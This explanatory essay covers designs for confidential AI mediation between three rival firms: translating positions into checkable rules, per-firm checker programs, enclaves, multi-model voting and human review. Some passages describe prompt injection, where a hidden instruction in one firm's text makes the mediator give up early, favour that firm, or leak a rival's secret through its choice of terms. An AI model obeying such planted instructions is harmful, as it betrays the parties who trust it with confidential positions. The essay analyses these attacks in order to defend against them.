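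Suppose B writes that it could wait half a year if both rivals do the same, but will not let "the state" inspect its product. The model turns this into a rule:

B accepts if the delay is at most 6 months, A and C both join, and the tester is not part of the state.

The last condition is still vague, so the model applies the rule to a public list of five candidate laboratories and shows B the result. B sees that the rule excludes the public university, which B would accept, and corrects the rule. The model can ask B any number of questions, because it has no access to the rivals' positions and so can't reveal them.

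With five laboratories and delays of one to six whole months, there are 30 packages. Each firm's confirmed statement becomes 30 yes-or-no marks, and a deal exists if all three firms mark the same package "yes". The firms have to agree only on which laboratories to list, not on what "the state" means.

This design also makes the mediator harder to manipulate. A's text never enters the prompt that interprets B's position, so a hidden instruction or slanted passage in it can't change how the model reads B. If B runs the model on its own computer and the firms compare their statements by multi-party computation, they don't need an enclave. The firms can still lie about their limits and draw conclusions from the answer, as they could with an ideal mediator. The comparison also can't find an option that isn't on the list.

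The weak point is the confirmation, because a busy lawyer may approve a formula without noticing a missing exception. Automatic checks may also miss it. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested two kinds of check on the errors models made when turning written problems into mathematical ones. The checks caught 89% and 94% of errors in the stated objective, but only 67% and 79% of errors in the constraints, which matter most here.

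B should therefore test the statement on actual packages. It can check all 30 by hand. If there were 1,029, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of exposing a mistake that affected 5% of the packages, but only about a 5% chance of exposing one that affected a single package. B could also have two different models translate its letter, then check only the packages on which the translations disagree, but it would miss any mistake that both models made.

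*zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) describes a similar design for contracts. Software translates a written agreement into executable rules, the buyer and seller both sign a hash of those rules, and an enclave later applies the rules to data about what happened. The signatures bind both parties to the executable version, so a translation error that neither notices becomes part of the deal.

### Evidence from auctions and course allocation

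Researchers have tested the translation step in markets where people struggle to state their preferences in a fixed format. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) simulated auctions with three bidders and six items. A model questioned each bidder and turned the answers into formal bids for combinations of items. When the model began with an open question, the auctions reached 75% of the maximum possible total value after two exchanges per bidder. A conventional method, which asked only about values and choices at given prices, needed ten exchanges per bidder to reach the same level.

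Prose was less useful for finding exact limits. The conventional method needed about ten fewer exchanges to learn a bidder's values perfectly than a hybrid that started with the model. A mediator might therefore use B's letter to estimate what B wants, then ask exact questions about the terms near B's limit. Huang and colleagues also lowered the model's guesses by a quarter to avoid overbidding. A mediator could similarly treat every doubtful condition as a refusal, which would prevent some false deals but also miss some real ones.

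In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how universities allocate courses. A student wrote one paragraph, and a model used it to answer questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. This raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3% compared with using a standard form alone, while having students answer 20 such questions themselves raised it by 14.2%. The model often made things up when the text was long and covered many courses, so the researchers had it list the courses in each schedule and compare them step by step.

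Language models, not real people, played the bidders and students in these experiments, and Huang and colleagues assumed that bidders were honest. Soumalias and colleagues also gave every course unlimited places, so students did not compete for them. More importantly, their method tolerates errors, because it learns from many comparisons and can in principle succeed if the model gets just over half of them right. But in a negotiation, overlooking B's one veto can produce a false deal, even if the model gets B's general preferences right.

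Two other systems combine free text with a statistical model of preferences. *LILO* (2025) uses a language model to convert a person's comments into judgments about which of two outcomes is better. *GUIDE* (2026) also builds conditional rules, which are closer to what B needs, and chooses each question by how informative the answer is likely to be. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) gives a reason to prefer a conventional program for the final comparison. It tested open models on matching students with colleges directly from lists of preferences, and no prompting strategy worked best for all of them.

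### Propose and ratify

The firms can instead let a model process all three positions and search for terms, but require each firm's own checker to approve the terms before the enclave releases them. A checker is a short program that the firm wrote and tested beforehand. In the original example, the session might go like this:

| Proposed terms | A's checker | B's checker | C's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
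| Government tester, three months | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Private tester, two months | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| University tester, two months | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The enclave releases only the last row and erases the others. *ConstraintBench* (2026) grades models in much the same way. A program checks the proposed solution against every constraint and ignores the model's own report of the solution's quality.

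A misread letter can no longer cause a false deal unless B's own checker is also wrong. A hidden instruction from A can't cause one either, because the checker is an ordinary program that doesn't follow instructions in text. A could try to misuse its own checker to learn what the model has proposed. But if the checker receives one package at a time and keeps no memory, it amounts to a list of acceptable packages, and A can only misreport its position.

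A hidden instruction can still make the model give up early or favor the terms that A likes best. It can also make the model leak a secret through its choice of terms. All three firms would accept a university tester for either one month or two, so A could instruct the model to choose one month only if B's product has failed a safety test. The firms can prevent this leak by having a short program choose among the acceptable packages under an agreed rule, such as picking the one with the longest delay.

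Checkers can be wrong too, especially if a model writes them. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that model-written checkers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections it analyzed came from checkers that rejected everything. B would never notice such a fault in use because it would only see rejections. Before using its checker, B should confirm that it accepts a package B would gladly sign.

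The surrounding software also needs testing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) found that only 0.7% to 2.3% of the model-written tests in its experiment were wrong, but the program that ran them silently failed every test of one common type. If an enclave counted a crashed checker as a refusal, the parties would miss a deal because of a software bug.

A short checker also can't judge an unexpected idea, such as launching on time but giving a university laboratory access for the first two months. B could use a model as its checker, but that would bring back the errors that ratification is meant to prevent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test on mathematics problems in which a model acting as checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Having B's lawyers examine unusual terms is safer, but the enclave would then have to release the terms before everyone had approved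 them.

### Why a "no" is harder to prove

The two possible answers make different claims:

- "Yes" means that every party accepts some package x in X.
- "No" means that for every package x in X, at least one party rejects it.

One package and three acceptances are enough to prove a "yes". Proving a "no" directly requires a rejection for each package, which is easy with 18 packages but not with 10 billion. Sometimes a "no" has a short proof, for example when B rules out every government laboratory and C insists on one. But nobody knows a method that always produces a short proof, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

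Graph coloring has the same asymmetry. *Small 5-chromatic unit-distance graphs in disks of radius 3/2, 5/4 and 23/20* (2026) describes a graph with 773 points that needs five colors. It lists a coloring with five colors, which a program can check edge by edge. A solver took about 17 seconds to find a proof that four colors aren't enough, and another program took about 15 seconds to check that proof.

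The firms could do the same for a "no" if they had confirmed formal statements. The proof would contain their positions, so the enclave would have to check it internally and report only that it was valid. If the model is free to invent terms, X has no complete list, and a "no" means only that the model found nothing, so "no deal found" would be more accurate.

Ratification catches only false deals, so how much it helps depends on which mistake the model tends to make. The models Heyman and Zylberberg tested mostly gave up on puzzles that had a solution, and ratification wouldn't catch that error. In Pati and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized only 16.8% of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable. A checker would catch those errors, because a model that claims a solution exists has to produce one.

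The firms can reduce missed deals by letting several models propose terms. The models don't need to vote, because the checkers reject bad proposals and one good one is enough. If three models each missed 20% of the available deals independently, all three would miss 0.8% of them. The real figure would be higher, because models often fail on the same cases.

### What the released terms reveal

Releasing the agreed terms reveals more than releasing only a "yes". Suppose the agreed rule picks the longest delay and the enclave releases "university tester, two months". B would have waited six months, so it can infer that a rival's limit with that tester is exactly two, and A can infer the same. C learns only that both rivals would wait at least two months, so the firm with the tightest limit reveals the most. Choosing at random among the acceptable packages would hide C's limit better, but the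 firms might get a delay of one month when they could have had two.

Releasing a price can reveal a party's exact limit. If the seller's minimum is $80 and the enclave announces the midpoint, $90, the seller knows that the buyer would have paid $100. This does little harm if the price is final, but the seller can use it in their next negotiation.

However, if the firms receive only a "yes", they must find the terms in open talks, where they may reveal just as much and still fail to agree. Releasing the terms makes more sense if the firms are ready to sign them.

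### Smaller safeguards

The firms can add further safeguards to either design:

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | Secrets in the wording of an answer | Whatever the permitted answer reveals | No explanation of a "no" |
| One run per party and matter | Searching for a rival's limit through repeated runs | One well-chosen false submission | No second chance after a missed deal |
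| Deposits | Pretending to want a deal in order to learn about rivals | Exaggerated limits | Money tied up, and penalties for honest mistakes |
| Delayed answers | Timing clues and rapid probing | Everything a single answer reveals | Deals that lose value during the wait |
| Several models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that the models share | More computing, and more models to vet |
| Human review | Misread phrases | Mistakes that nobody flags | Some loss of confidentiality |

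An enclave that erases everything can't count earlier sessions, so the parties need another way to limit reruns. The simplest is for a party to refuse another session. If every session uses new encryption keys, A can't run the mediator against B again unless B sends a new submission or someone breaks the enclave. But A could act through a subsidiary, or ask about a slightly different product and call it a new matter, so the contract has to define "party" and "matter". The firms might allow another run after six months, or whenever all three request one. The limit also helps a mediator that must sometimes break off talks, as in Hörner and colleagues' model of war, because the parties can't just start again.

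A deposit works only if the enclave or a court can detect a broken promise. With ratification, a firm could lose its deposit if it refused to sign terms that its own checker had accepted. Suppose A does not intend to wait, expects to learn something worth $200,000, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the session will end in agreed terms. The deposit then has to exceed $400,000 to deter A. A deposit wouldn't deter a seller from claiming a minimum of $60 instead of $20, since that seller would willingly sign any deal that results. In Liu and Green's system, a program on a public ledger holds the money and divides it according to the enclave's result. Outsiders can also see on the ledger how much money is at stake, which rival firms might prefer to hide.

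If every answer takes 30 days, finding a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $100 takes seven months instead of an afternoon. That pace may suit companies negotiating over patents, but it would suit the three firms poorly, because a month's wait would use up half the delay that C is willing to accept.

### Votes by several models

Taking a majority vote among several models may add little protection against one model's mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

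The models came from three developers, yet all of them often made the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three models and a correlation of 0.56, the result is about 1.4. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the majority did worse than the average model, at 68% compared with 71%.

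Adding weaker models makes the votes more independent but not necessarily more accurate. A panel of six leading and five small open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent voters, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time on the first set. This is a problem for the firms, who would probably have to rely on open models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so votes may become less independent as models improve.

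*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result on a task closer to mediation. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

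Neither experiment tested whether voting helps against planted instructions. The firms could also require a unanimous "yes", which would reduce false deals, but a single model's misreading could then cause a missed deal.

### When to involve a person

The mediator could refer doubtful cases to a human reviewer, but it first has to recognize them. Disagreement between models is an unreliable signal. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and about 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Referring every disagreement would have sent 681 cases to a person and still missed those errors. Trust-or-Escalate, a method that Kohli cites, uses one model's confidence to decide what to refer and offers a provable guarantee, though such guarantees generally depend on realistic test cases.

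A reviewer who reads all three submissions becomes the trusted person the firms wanted to avoid. The firms can limit what the reviewer learns by showing only a disputed phrase, without names or figures. That may be enough to decide whether "the state" includes a public university, although the reviewer might guess which firm wrote the phrase.

The firms can infer from a referral, as from an "unsure", that their case was close. The mediator could hide this by also referring some cases at random. If 5% of cases are doubtful and the mediator also refers 5% of the rest at random, about half of the referred cases are doubtful.

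*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) proposes, for a different task, that solvers check every case for consistency and people check only a small sample for correctness. The firms could similarly have a program compare all their statements while each firm's own lawyers review a sample of what the model wrote on that firm's behalf. The lawyers already know their client's position, so this review reveals nothing to the other firms.
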